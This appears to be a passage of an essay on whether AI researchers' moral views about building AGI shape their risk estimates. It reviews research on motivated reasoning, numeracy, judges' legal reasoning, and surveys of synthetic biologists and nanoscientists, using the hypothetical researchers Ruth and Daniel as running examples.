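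Daniel still can't ignore the study. The report is nine times as probable if the technique doesn't work as if it does (0.9 against 0.1), and that ratio is the same for him and Ruth. Bayes' rule lowers Daniel's confidence that the technique works from 90% to 50%, and Ruth's from 10% to about 1%. The Cultural Cognition Project defines confirmation bias as letting a prior belief decide how much weight new evidence gets. If Daniel dropped only to 85% because the report clashed with what he already thought, he would be showing confirmation bias by that definition. So an experiment measuring how far people's beliefs move can detect a bias that ratings of a study's quality can't, if the experimenter knows how far those beliefs should have moved.

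Party cues have a similar weakness. Someone who thinks their party usually supports good policies has a reason to treat its endorsement of a policy as evidence that the policy is good. Similarly, if an AI researcher learned that a colleague with an excellent record took an argument about risk seriously, she would be right to reconsider it, whatever she hoped was true.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, discuss the same problem in the American argument about global warming. Democrats tend to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. A popular explanation is that Republicans reject evidence they don't like. Druckman and McGrath think such reasoning may be common but is hard to identify, partly because people who sincerely want the right answer may trust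 different sources. Suppose a scientist says that humans are causing the warming. A listener who thinks scientists are right nine times out of ten on such matters should multiply the odds that humans are the cause by 9, while one who thinks scientists are right only half the time should leave the odds unchanged.

That may not settle the question, since a person can distrust scientists because of what they say. But it does affect what would change someone's mind. If Daniel dismisses warnings about AI because he doesn't trust the people who issue them, he might listen to the same warning from an engineer he respects. That engineer probably won't persuade him if his real reason is that he couldn't bear to give up his work.

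In the doctoral thesis *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, Tappin (2018) concluded from six studies of American politics that people's desires and political identities may bias their beliefs, but that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In Tappin's view, a researcher who calls a belief biased needs to show that it departs systematically from a well-specified standard of correct reasoning. Daniel's example had such a standard because its numbers were made up. No such standard exists for the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe, so nobody can call Ruth's 30% or Daniel's 1% biased from the number alone.

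Defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation, including Peter Ditto, co-author of the moral coherence account, are not persuaded. Critics objected that the studies in a meta-analysis of partisan bias by Ditto and several colleagues might show people updating rationally. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied that the team had picked the studies least open to this explanation. He added that most scientists and laypeople regard such results as bias, though their opinion is weak evidence about what Bayes' rule permits. Still, there are good reasons to ask scientists to judge a study's methods without regard to its result, because if all journal reviewers reasoned as Daniel did about the safety technique, surprising findings would be hard to publish even when they were correct.

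In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Williams (2023) argues that attachment to a party makes people want to advocate for it, as a press secretary does, and that this biases their beliefs. An experiment by Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, partly supports this idea. Using a design that separates motives from prior beliefs, they found no sign that knowing a party's position distorted how people processed other information about a ballot proposal. They did find a distortion when they assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. They tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, AI researchers who argue about risk in public may be more prone to it than colleagues who stay out of the debate. But nobody assigned these researchers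 a side, and they may be arguing for theirs because the evidence convinced them.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the essay experiment on the death penalty, because random assignment should have given the two groups of readers similar prior beliefs.

### Is it always wrong to let morality affect a belief?

If Ruth's moral view did raise her estimate, that would depart from the rational model, but many people don't think such a departure is always a fault.

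*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, by the psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, reports three studies of whether people think moral considerations can justify a belief. Participants let these considerations count in two ways. They required less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one. They also sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a reason to hold it, and so recommended beliefs that the evidence supported poorly.

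This is a little surprising, because people generally say they care about evidence. In an earlier survey that Cusimano and Lombrozo cite, 78% of participants agreed with statements such as that they find it important to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence.

Most philosophers who study knowledge side with Elizabeth. William Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, gave the classic statement of this view when he wrote that it is wrong for anyone ever to believe anything "upon insufficient evidence". In his best-known example, a shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe that it is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford thought the owner was guilty of the deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived. An AI company could be in the shipowner's position.

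Other philosophers have defended exceptions. Blaise Pascal and William James argued that a person can be justified in believing in God without proof. Sarah Stroud argues that friendship requires giving a friend the benefit of the doubt. Rima Basu and Renée Bolinger argue that it can be wrong to form a belief about somebody from statistics about their race or sex, even if the statistics are accurate, but Georgi Gardiner disagrees.

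Most of these exceptions are hard to apply to Ruth's 30%. Stroud, Basu and Bolinger write about what we owe to the person a belief is about, and Ruth doesn't owe it to anyone to think badly of AGI's prospects. Daniel might do better by arguing that his belief is useful. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a study in which participants thought people should be overly optimistic once they had decided on a course of action, when optimism might help, but not while they were still deciding. A founder who has committed to building AGI could perhaps make the same argument. But so could the shipowner, and in both cases other people bear most of the risk.

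The exception most relevant to AI is the idea that a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would be worse. "This system is safe" is such a belief, and it seems reasonable to demand a lot of evidence before accepting it. But this is an argument about when to accept a claim or act on it, and it doesn't justify changing the probability assigned to the claim.

Raising the probability because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice. The researcher in the earlier example judges by results and thinks that a catastrophe would cost 20 times the benefit. If the evidence supports a risk of 2%, the expected cost is 0.4 times the benefit, so she should approve. If she raises her estimate to 10% because catastrophe would be so terrible, the expected cost becomes twice the benefit and she objects. But the factor of 20 already accounts for how terrible it would be. She could still object at 2% by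 arguing that 20 is far too low or that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Her colleagues could then see that she was making a moral argument and answer it as one, which they can't do if she builds it into her risk estimate.

Some bias might also be good for a field as a whole. In *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, Peters draws on research into confirmation bias to reject a common view in the philosophy of science, that values are illegitimate whenever they drive inquiry towards a predetermined conclusion. People are good at finding arguments for what they already believe, so a group with committed members on both sides may uncover more than a group of neutral ones. If that is right, AI research may be better off with both Ruth and Daniel in it. But a government that asks only one of them for a risk estimate gets that person's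 bias without hearing the other's arguments against it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what would change people's answers, or make the fit weaker. In simplified form, the predictions are:

| | New evidence about the risk | A purely moral argument | Looking only within one community | Clearer, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts drive morals** | Moral views change | Estimates don't change | Fit remains | Fit remains |
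| **Morals drive facts** | Inherent views don't change | Estimates change | Fit remains | Fit remains |
| **Something else drives both** | Moral views don't change | Estimates don't change | Fit shrinks | Fit remains |
| **The questionnaire creates it** | Moral answers may appear to change | Risk answers may appear to change | Fit remains | Fit shrinks |

Real results would be less clear, since several of the explanations may be true at once. The comparison would also have to be within the community that shaped the researchers' opinions. If they got both opinions from their university friends, comparing people within the same company wouldn't reveal that influence.

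New risks could help separate the effect of moral views from that of prior beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project points out that motivated reasoning and reliance on prior beliefs lead to different predictions about novel issues, on which people have no prior beliefs. Suppose somebody invents a new way of training AI systems, and researchers who think AGI is wrong immediately rate it as more dangerous than their colleagues do. They can't be relying on an old opinion about that method, although they might be relying on old opinions about similar ones.

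Researchers whose risk estimates don't fit their moral views are also informative. A commenter in the online discussion *Climate change is extremely convenient for the left to promote leftist policies* recommends looking at such mixed cases for global warming, citing figures that about 24% of conservative Republicans accept that humans are causing it and about 19% of liberal Democrats don't. An AI researcher who thinks building AGI is admirable but puts the risk at 30% presumably didn't base that estimate on her moral view. But as the commenter warns, the bias may be stronger on one side than on the other, so simply counting the mixed cases could mislead.

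Researchers' beliefs about AGI's benefits offer another test. Suppose researchers judge AGI by its expected results and count a catastrophe as a harm of 20. Those who expect a benefit of 1 will object if they put the risk above 5%, while those who expect a benefit of 4 will object only if they put it above 20%. So among researchers who object for this reason, those who expect larger benefits should tend to give higher risk estimates, because otherwise they wouldn't object. Moral coherence predicts the opposite, because the more wrong AGI seems to someone, the more dangerous and less useful it should also seem. The objectors who see the most danger should then expect the least benefit. Finding that pattern would be evidence against the view that factual beliefs shape moral views, but it wouldn't show that the influence runs the other way, because halo answers would produce the same pattern.

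## Does expertise loosen the fit or tighten it?

In Liu and Ditto's survey, moral and factual beliefs matched more closely among people who thought they knew a lot about the issue. AI researchers presumably think they know a lot about AI, so the fit may be tighter among them than among the public. But Liu and Ditto measured knowledge by asking people how much they knew, and someone can feel very well informed about the death penalty after years of reading one side's arguments.

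Expertise could either tighten or loosen the fit between researchers' moral views and their risk estimates. Experts know more arguments and are better at spotting flaws, which could help them defend whatever their moral views incline them to believe. But training may also teach people to set their feelings aside when they answer questions in their own field. Experiments on people who are good with numbers give the first idea weak support at best. An experiment on judges supports the second, but only for questions of law.

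### The three moderators

A *moderator* is a variable that strengthens or weakens the relation between two others. Suppose the correlation between thinking AGI wrong and thinking it dangerous were 0.3 among people who said they knew little about AI, and 0.6 among people who said they knew a lot. Self-perceived knowledge would then be a moderator. Liu and colleagues list it along with two others, moral conviction and political conservatism.

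According to Pacific Standard, Liu and Ditto found it "particularly disheartening" that people who had strong convictions and thought they knew a lot were more likely to cite facts to support their moral positions. Many AI researchers who argue publicly about risk probably fit that description.

Causation could also run the other way, with the fit making people feel knowledgeable. If all of a person's beliefs about stem cell research support the same conclusion, the subject may seem simple, and she may think she understands it. People's confidence in their decisions about the coal mine seems to have arisen in much the same way.

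Conviction and self-perceived knowledge probably overlap too, because people who care a lot about an issue tend to read about it. Knowledge could therefore look like a moderator even if conviction were the only real one.

Conservatism is probably the least useful of the three for predicting how AI researchers think. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's commentary, Liu and Ditto's result is some evidence that conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning, but there is much stronger evidence that liberals and conservatives are about equally prone to it.

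### Good reasoners and the gun control table

According to the same commentary, people who are good at deliberate reasoning may be more vulnerable to motivated reasoning, because they are better at interpreting disputed evidence to fit the conclusions they favor.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea with a small table of numbers. Here is one version, with the figures that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses to illustrate the task:

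| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| **Cities that banned carrying concealed handguns** | 223 | 75 |
| **Cities that did not** | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime go up or down than cities without one. Crime went up in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so cities with a ban did better. It is easy to conclude the opposite by looking only at the raw counts, because 223 is much bigger than 107 and much bigger than 75, the number of cities with a ban where crime went down.

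Each participant saw one of four tables, all containing the same numbers. Two tables presented the numbers as evidence about the ban, and two presented them as results from a trial of a skin cream for rashes. Within each pair, the column headings were swapped, so the same numbers supported opposite conclusions. Every participant also took a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

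Numerate people should disagree less about gun control than other people do if the disagreement comes from an inability to follow the evidence, but more if people use their abilities to protect their political group's position.

59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun control problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that a conservative Republican with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was 21 percentage points more likely than one with three to read the table correctly when it showed the ban increasing crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed the ban decreasing crime. For liberal Democrats, the estimated advantage was 32 points when the correct answer suited their politics and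 11 when it didn't.

Participants of both parties were therefore better at reading tables when the correct answer suited their politics. Their advantage over people whose politics didn't suit the answer was 25 points at low numeracy and 45 points at high numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their ability selectively. They accepted the tempting answer when it suited them, getting the question wrong like everyone else, but looked again and found the mistake when it didn't. An AI researcher could do the same without making a bad argument. If Ruth checks every paper that makes AI look safe and skims the ones that make it look dangerous, each flaw she finds may be real, but her 30% risk estimate will still be too high.

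In their view, this behaviour can be quite rational for the individual. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but it can greatly affect what his friends think of him. This argument applies less neatly to AI researchers, because their opinions about risk could affect how carefully they build powerful systems. However, they also need their colleagues' good opinion.

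The extra 20 points of disagreement among numerate people had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference might have been as small as 4. The extra disagreement could also come from sound reasoning, because a numerate person who already has good reasons to think gun bans work is right to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite.

### The replications

The result has not held up well. Persson and four colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Preregistration means recording the research plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to hunt for a favourable result afterwards. Other researchers have described the outcome as a failure to replicate and as mixed.

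Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, classified its results as mixed. Before running their own study, they counted three papers with mixed results, six that had failed to reproduce the original finding, and one independent team, in Australia, that had reproduced it.

Even that count depends on how a successful replication is defined. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), one of the six supposed failures, reports reproducing the effect but finding that highly numerate people were no more polarized than the rest. The second result is the important one for whether expertise tightens the fit.

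Two of the original researchers had argued that the failures might come from small samples that didn't represent typical Americans. So Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and gave each participant a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

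People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them, so numerate people were no more polarized than anyone else.

For gun control, the topic of the original study, the pattern was the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues found. Politics made a difference of about 19 points among people below the median on numeracy and about 2 points among people above it. The pattern for taxation looked more like the original result. Neither pattern was statistically significant, and we would expect some variation by chance across five topics.

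Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people beforehand what they believed about the policy. Accounting for those beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, to 8.1 points. So people seem to read evidence in a way that suits their side, and being good with numbers doesn't seem to make this better or worse.

Other research also gives little support to the idea that good reasoners are more biased:

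- McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a range of controversial scientific issues and found very little evidence of motivated reasoning. People with better reasoning ability simply tended to hold more pro-science beliefs.
- In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies in ways that suited their attitudes. Numeracy had no significant effect on this bias, but the statistics were too inconclusive to rule one out.
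- Tappin devoted five studies in his thesis to the question, and concluded that the evidence couldn't settle it either way.

None of this is direct evidence about experts, because the experiments tested how well members of the public reason, not how much they know about a subject. The gun control table contained everything a participant needed. An AI researcher estimating the chance of catastrophe has no such table and must decide which of several hundred arguments deserve attention. That leaves much more room for a moral view to influence the estimate, and perhaps more room for knowledge to correct that influence.

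### Judges

In 2016 Kahan and several co-authors published *Ideology or situation sense*, an experiment in which 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public answered the same legal problems. According to Temple Law School's summary of the research, the judges were divided along cultural lines on climate change and marijuana legalization, just as the public was. They therefore had commitments that could have biased their legal answers.

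In one problem, participants decided whether some people had broken a law against littering. The people were helping immigrants in one version and were construction workers in the other. The researchers grouped participants by cultural worldview. Roughly, "Egalitarian Communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility, while "Hierarchical Individualists" favour traditional authority and individual freedom. If judges were protecting their own side, the egalitarian ones should have been harder on the construction workers than on the people helping immigrants.

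*Ideology or situation sense* reports that egalitarian judges were slightly easier on the construction workers than on the people helping immigrants. Hierarchical judges were too, although they were more likely than egalitarian judges to find the construction workers guilty. All these differences were small. Among hierarchical lawyers, 33% found that the construction workers had broken the law and 40% found that the people helping immigrants had. Bias would predict a gap in this direction, but with only 217 lawyers split between worldviews and versions of the case, 7 points could easily be chance.

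Members of the public answered the legal problems along cultural lines, and law students did too, though somewhat less. Kahan and his co-authors conclude that legal training and experience give people what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to recognize what matters in a case, and that this protects their professional judgment from their cultural loyalties.

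The training may not account for all of the difference. The researchers compared different people at different stages of a career, rather than following students until they became judges. People who can't keep their politics out of legal questions may be less likely to become judges.

Judges can also agree on the right answer more easily than AI researchers can. What a littering law means depends partly on how trained lawyers read it, so agreement among judges is some evidence that they are correct. AI researchers could all agree on a badly wrong estimate of the chance that AGI escapes human control, because that chance doesn't depend on how they interpret the question.

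The protection covered only legal reasoning, and the same judges were still divided about climate change. So if AI researchers resemble judges, their moral views should have less influence on their answers to questions inside their field, but not to questions outside it.

AI researchers' expertise covers only part of what determines the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. They can often run an experiment to find out whether a certain training method makes a model deceive its testers, and colleagues will correct them if they get it wrong. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do with AI, which machine learning courses don't teach. Nor has anyone been able to practise by making many predictions about AGI and seeing how they turned out.

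The fit is plausibly loose for narrow technical questions and tighter for broad ones. Ruth and Daniel might agree about whether a safety technique passed its latest test, even if Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Daniel puts it at 1%.

### Feeling like an expert

The people in Liu and Ditto's survey who thought they knew a lot had a tighter fit. Knowledge may still protect people from bias, because thinking that you know a lot can have its own effects, whether or not you are right.

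Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, a few of which the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance in general, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed to know more about places that didn't exist.

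People's ratings of their own knowledge therefore partly measure how willing they are to claim knowledge. Some of Liu and Ditto's "knowledgeable" participants may have known a lot about the deterrent effect of executions. Others may have been people who give confident opinions on anything and could easily rely on their moral views when they have no facts.

Feeling like an expert might also make people less willing to listen. Ottati and colleagues (2015) called this the *earned dogmatism* effect, and proposed that people who feel expert allow themselves to be dogmatic because society allows experts to be. In their experiments, people who had just been made to feel more expert described themselves as less open-minded. Calin-Jageman later repeated the experiments and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others, so it is at best less general than it first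 seemed.

These participants felt like experts without having gained any expertise. AI researchers usually have both the feeling and the knowledge, and the two may have opposite effects on the fit. People can also feel like experts on questions outside their expertise. Someone who designs chips for AI companies is an expert on AI in one sense, and might feel like an authority on whether AGI will kill everyone, though she may have thought about it very little.

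Two Swedish studies of risk and benefit suggest that results depend heavily on whether researchers test people's thinking or ask them to describe it. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, 41 university students rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities, from taking ecstasy to drinking tea. They also took a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an obvious but wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

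The correlation between a student's risk ratings and benefit ratings averaged −0.54. It was weaker among students who did better on the reflection test. The correlation between test score and this risk-benefit correlation was 0.44, although with only 41 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.66.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, expected to find something similar in a much larger sample of 3,228 people, though they measured *need for cognition*, or how much people say they enjoy thinking. They found the opposite. Among the 635 people with the highest scores, those who saw more benefit to humans in a technology tended to see less harm to humans in it, with correlations from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccination. Among the 500 people with the lowest scores, the correlations for all five technologies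 were positive, from 0.34 to 0.44.

The two studies also made different comparisons. The first compared each person's answers across activities, while the second compared different people's answers about one technology, which is more like the fit among AI researchers. Enjoying thinking may tighten the link between risk and benefit while being good at thinking loosens it, but there may be a simpler explanation.

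### How measurement can create a moderator

The positive correlations in the low group mean that people who thought vaccines did more good also tended to think vaccines did more harm. Someone could sensibly believe this about a powerful drug, but it is surprising to find it for pesticides, food additives and everything else in the study.

Careless answering could produce this pattern. The need for cognition questionnaire had 30 statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twelve were about enjoying thinking and 18 were about disliking it, so Sleboda and Lagerkvist reversed the scores for those 18. Someone who gave every statement a 4 without reading it would score 12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84. That score would fall in the low group, which was everyone more than one standard deviation below the average and works out to scores under about 87.5.

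Suppose he also gave fairly high ratings to the harms and benefits of every technology, and other careless people did the same but differed in how high they went. One might tick 7 for everything and another 9. Harm and benefit ratings would then rise together across these people, even though none had expressed a real opinion. The low group's average ratings were in fact all a little above the middle of the scale. Sleboda and Lagerkvist don't offer this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the negative correlations in the high group. But it could make need for cognition look like a much stronger moderator than it is.

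Random noise can also create a moderator. The *reliability* of an answer is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences of opinion, rather than from noise such as mood, guessing or misreading the question. A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation is noise.

Noise doesn't affect how much people's real moral and factual opinions vary together, but it makes both sets of answers more spread out. The correlation coefficient divides the first quantity by the second, so noise makes it smaller:

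observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of moral answers × reliability of factual answers)

Suppose the true correlation between moral views and risk beliefs is 0.6 in each of two groups. People in the first group have hardly thought about the subject, and their answers to both questions have a reliability of 0.5, so the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30. People in the second group have firm opinions, and their answers have a reliability of 0.9, so the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.54. The observed correlation is almost twice as high in the second group because its answers are less noisy, not because its members have greater moral coherence.

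This is a problem for two of Liu and Ditto's three moderators. People who have strong moral convictions or think they know the subject well probably give much the same answers from one week to the next. Someone who has never thought about stem cell research might rate it a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday. The fit could therefore be tighter among committed and confident people partly, or even entirely, because their answers are more reliable. Liu and Ditto asked several questions about each issue, which lets researchers average out some of the noise, so the distortion may have been smaller than in the example.

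Comparing slopes instead of correlations wouldn't solve the problem. A slope is the average rise in the risk estimate for each extra point on the moral scale, and noise in the moral answers flattens it. In the example, the slope would shrink to half its true value in the group without firm opinions, and to nine-tenths in the other.

The same distortion could affect a comparison between AI researchers and the public. Researchers have usually thought much more about AGI, so their answers should be more reliable. Suppose expertise loosens the fit, with a true correlation of 0.5 among researchers and 0.6 among the public. If both measures have a reliability of 0.9 among researchers and 0.5 among the public, a survey will find correlations of 0.45 and 0.30, and expertise will appear to tighten the fit.

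Dividing each observed correlation by the square root in the formula undoes this and gives 0.5 and 0.6 again. But that requires measuring reliability separately in each group, for example by asking the same people the same questions a few weeks later. Even retesting wouldn't catch people who give high ratings to everything, because they would probably do so again.

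## Do scientists' values predict the risks they see in other technologies?

Synthetic biologists who think their field is risky are somewhat less likely than their colleagues to think it is morally acceptable. This is perhaps the closest thing to a measurement of how moral views and risk estimates move together among people who build a technology. Other surveys have asked nanoscientists about their politics, sense of duty and views on regulation. Synthetic biologists and nanoscientists resemble AI researchers more than students or website visitors do, because they know their subject and their careers depend on it. But the surveys mostly asked whether a technology is "risky", not how likely it is to do harm.

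### Probability, risk and policy

Suppose two nanoscientists, Maya and Tom, agree there is a 2% chance that a new coating causes lung disease in factory workers. Maya calls this a high risk because the workers never agreed to it, and she wants the government to ban the coating until someone tests it. Tom calls it a low risk because the disease would be treatable, and he would let the company go ahead with a warning label.

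Maya and Tom both gave a 2% probability of harm, but they rated the "risk" differently and preferred different policies. Neither made a mistake. A policy preference should depend on values, because it involves deciding how much a sick worker matters compared with a useful product. The word "risky" is vague enough that values can affect those ratings too. This would be an example of moral coherence only if Maya's disapproval had raised her probability estimate.

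A single risk rating can also cover several kinds of harm. In *Opinion on Nanotechnology*, a survey of experts, respondents distinguished health and environmental risks from what the researchers called "social risks", such as invasion of privacy and the use of nanotechnology in weapons. Two scientists may both strongly agree that nanotechnology is risky, one thinking of toxic dust and the other of government surveillance.

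### Synthetic biologists

Synthetic biology is the design of new biological parts and systems, and the redesign of natural ones, for uses such as medicine and energy. In *The values of synthetic biology*, Rose, Howell and colleagues surveyed US-based researchers who had published on the subject between 2000 and 2015. About 46% of the 1,748 people they contacted responded. The final sample included 732 synthetic biologists and 57 people who worked on the field's ethical, legal and social implications.

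Respondents used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that synthetic biology is morally acceptable, risky for society and beneficial for society. They also said how much guidance religion gave them in everyday life and how liberal or conservative they were. Two more questions asked whether existing regulations were sufficient, first for research and then for applications. For the synthetic biologists, the results were:

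| | Morally acceptable | Research rules sufficient | Application rules sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees more benefit** | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Sees more risk** | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| **More religious** | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| **More conservative** | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

These are standardized regression coefficients. The −0.18 means that researchers who rate risk one standard deviation higher (about one point on the scale) tend to rate moral acceptability 0.18 standard deviations lower, allowing for other factors. The five coefficients between −0.04 and 0.04 are too small to distinguish from zero.

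These scientists' moral views are related to their judgments of risk and benefit, but the link with risk is modest. Someone who strongly agreed that synthetic biology is risky would be expected to rate its moral acceptability only about half a point lower than someone who strongly disagreed. The same comparison for benefits gives a difference of about 1.4 points.

Sound reasoning could easily produce this link between moral views and risk ratings, because judging whether something is morally acceptable means weighing everything relevant, including its risks. Rose and colleagues used risk ratings to help explain moral views, but they would also have found a link if they had run the regression the other way round.

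Religion and politics predicted moral views even after Rose and colleagues controlled for perceived risks and benefits, although they explained only another 3.5% of the variation. Some religious and conservative researchers apparently have moral doubts that don't come from expecting worse results. If moral coherence is strong, these researchers should also see more risk and less benefit than their colleagues. The published models don't test this, because they use risk and benefit only as predictors.

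*Scientists' and the Public's Views of Synthetic Biology* (Howell, Scheufele and colleagues, 2020) compared researchers in the field with a representative sample of American adults. Religion and ideology were related to views of synthetic biology in both groups, but in different ways. A link between values and beliefs found in the public may therefore not exist among experts.

The survey included some statements closer to a judgment of synthetic biology in itself, apart from its consequences. About 26% of researchers agreed, or neither agreed nor disagreed, that it allows people to "play God", which a person can believe even about a perfectly safe experiment. Comparing the risk ratings with these answers would have been a better test of moral coherence than comparing them with moral acceptability.

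Among the 57 researchers who studied ethical, legal and social implications, neither religion nor politics significantly predicted moral acceptability. Rose and colleagues suggest that people who study ethics may rely less on religion and politics as shortcuts. But the coefficient for religion was −0.21 in this group, almost twice as large as among the synthetic biologists. With 57 people, chance can easily move a coefficient by 0.2, so the survey couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one it found among the synthetic biologists.

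### What nanoscientists think they owe the public

Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, where a substance can behave quite differently than it does in larger pieces. *Scientists’ Ethical Obligations and Social Responsibility for Nanotechnology Research* (Corley, Kim and Scheufele, 2015) reports a 2011 survey of 444 highly cited US nanoscientists, about 32% of those contacted. The survey's questions were about duties, so it is relevant to deontological views.

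The scientists rated eight statements about ethics from one to five. They overwhelmingly agreed that laboratory directors must protect workers from unhealthy exposure to nanomaterials. They mostly rejected the idea that scientists are responsible when other people misuse their discoveries (average 1.85) and were divided on whether scientists share responsibility for use and misuse (average 3.11).

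Scientists who thought nanotechnology was risky for society tended to accept more responsibility. In Corley and colleagues' five regression models, the coefficients for perceived risk ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. The models explained 5% to 12% of the variation in the answers, and Corley and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

They also calculated a statistic called gamma, which was 0.187. This means that in about 59% of the pairs of scientists who gave different risk ratings and different answers about shared responsibility, the one who saw more risk also accepted more responsibility. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, this would be true of about half the pairs.

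It is sensible to feel more responsible for something you think is dangerous, as gun owners presumably do for their guns. Influence could also run the other way, since a scientist with a strong sense of duty might look harder for dangers and find more of them. That wouldn't necessarily be a bias, because the dangers she found might be real ones that her colleagues had missed.

One of the eight statements says that a discovery is in itself neither good nor bad and that only its use matters, which comes close to denying that a discovery can be inherently wrong. Nanoscientists who saw more risk were not more likely to reject this statement, as they should have been if they also tended to see something wrong in the science itself. The gamma was 0.033, which means that among pairs of nanoscientists who differed on both risk and the statement, the one who saw more risk agreed more with the statement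 about 52% of the time.

This is weak evidence against a strong fit with inherent evaluations, because the statement is about discoveries in general. A scientist might reject it because she thinks knowledge is good in itself, which is the opposite of thinking that nanotechnology is wrong.

Perceived benefits had no significant link with responsibility in the regressions. That may be because nearly everyone thought nanotechnology was useful, with an average rating of 4.77 out of 5, so the ratings varied too little to predict much.

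### Values and ratings of risk

A better way to look for distortion is to test what predicts scientists' risk ratings. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, did this with 404 experts in the United States and Canada: 180 scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials, 121 who study the effects on health and the environment, and 103 government agency staff, mostly regulators. Each expert rated 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in the air around a factory, from "almost no risk" to "high risk".

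Developers saw the least risk and regulators saw the most, with a gap of a little under half a standard deviation on an index combining the 14 ratings. When asked to weigh risks against benefits overall, 61% of developers said the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of the health and environment group and 28% of regulators. Regulators were also about twice as likely as developers to say they didn't know.

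The three groups largely agreed, however, on how the situations ranked by risk. All of them rated nanomaterials in computer chips the least risky. Perhaps they had similar knowledge of the dangers but differed in how much danger they counted as "moderate risk", as Maya and Tom did.

Beaudrie and colleagues then looked for individual attitudes that predicted the index. They tested social and political values, found no significant effect in the final model, and left them out. Taken at face value, this suggests that conservative and liberal experts see about the same risk in nanomaterials.

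But the final model also included two attitudes to regulation. Experts who preferred precaution gave higher risk ratings (a coefficient of 0.19), and those who trusted markets and voluntary schemes gave slightly lower ones (−0.10). Political values may still have had an indirect influence through these attitudes. For example, if conservatives see less risk because they trust markets, a model that includes trust in markets will show little separate effect of conservatism.

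The result for precaution is also hard to interpret, because the attitude might be a consequence of the risk rating, even though Beaudrie and colleagues used it as a predictor. One statement used to measure it was that government should restrict commercial development of nanotechnology until researchers have studied how to control the risks. Another was that current rules are inadequate because they ignore the special properties of nanomaterials. Anyone who thinks nanomaterials are dangerous has a good reason to agree with both.

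The best predictor of the experts' views of nanomaterials was how risky they thought other technologies were. Their combined rating of ten hazards, including vaccines, nuclear power, mobile phones and lead paint, had a coefficient of 0.41. Adding it to the model explained another 15% of the variation in those views, more than any other step.

It isn't obvious what this measures. Some experts may believe that technology in general is more dangerous than their colleagues think. Others may be gloomy, or tend to give high ratings on any scale. Still, it is striking that someone's opinion of mobile phones and food additives could predict their view of nanomaterials better than whether they develop or regulate them.

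*Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (Ho, Scheufele and Corley, 2011) compared how experts and the public judge nanotechnology. The public relied on religious beliefs when judging its risks, while experts relied on how much they trusted scientists. Trust in scientists and deference to scientific authority were related to perceived benefits in both groups, but more strongly in the public.

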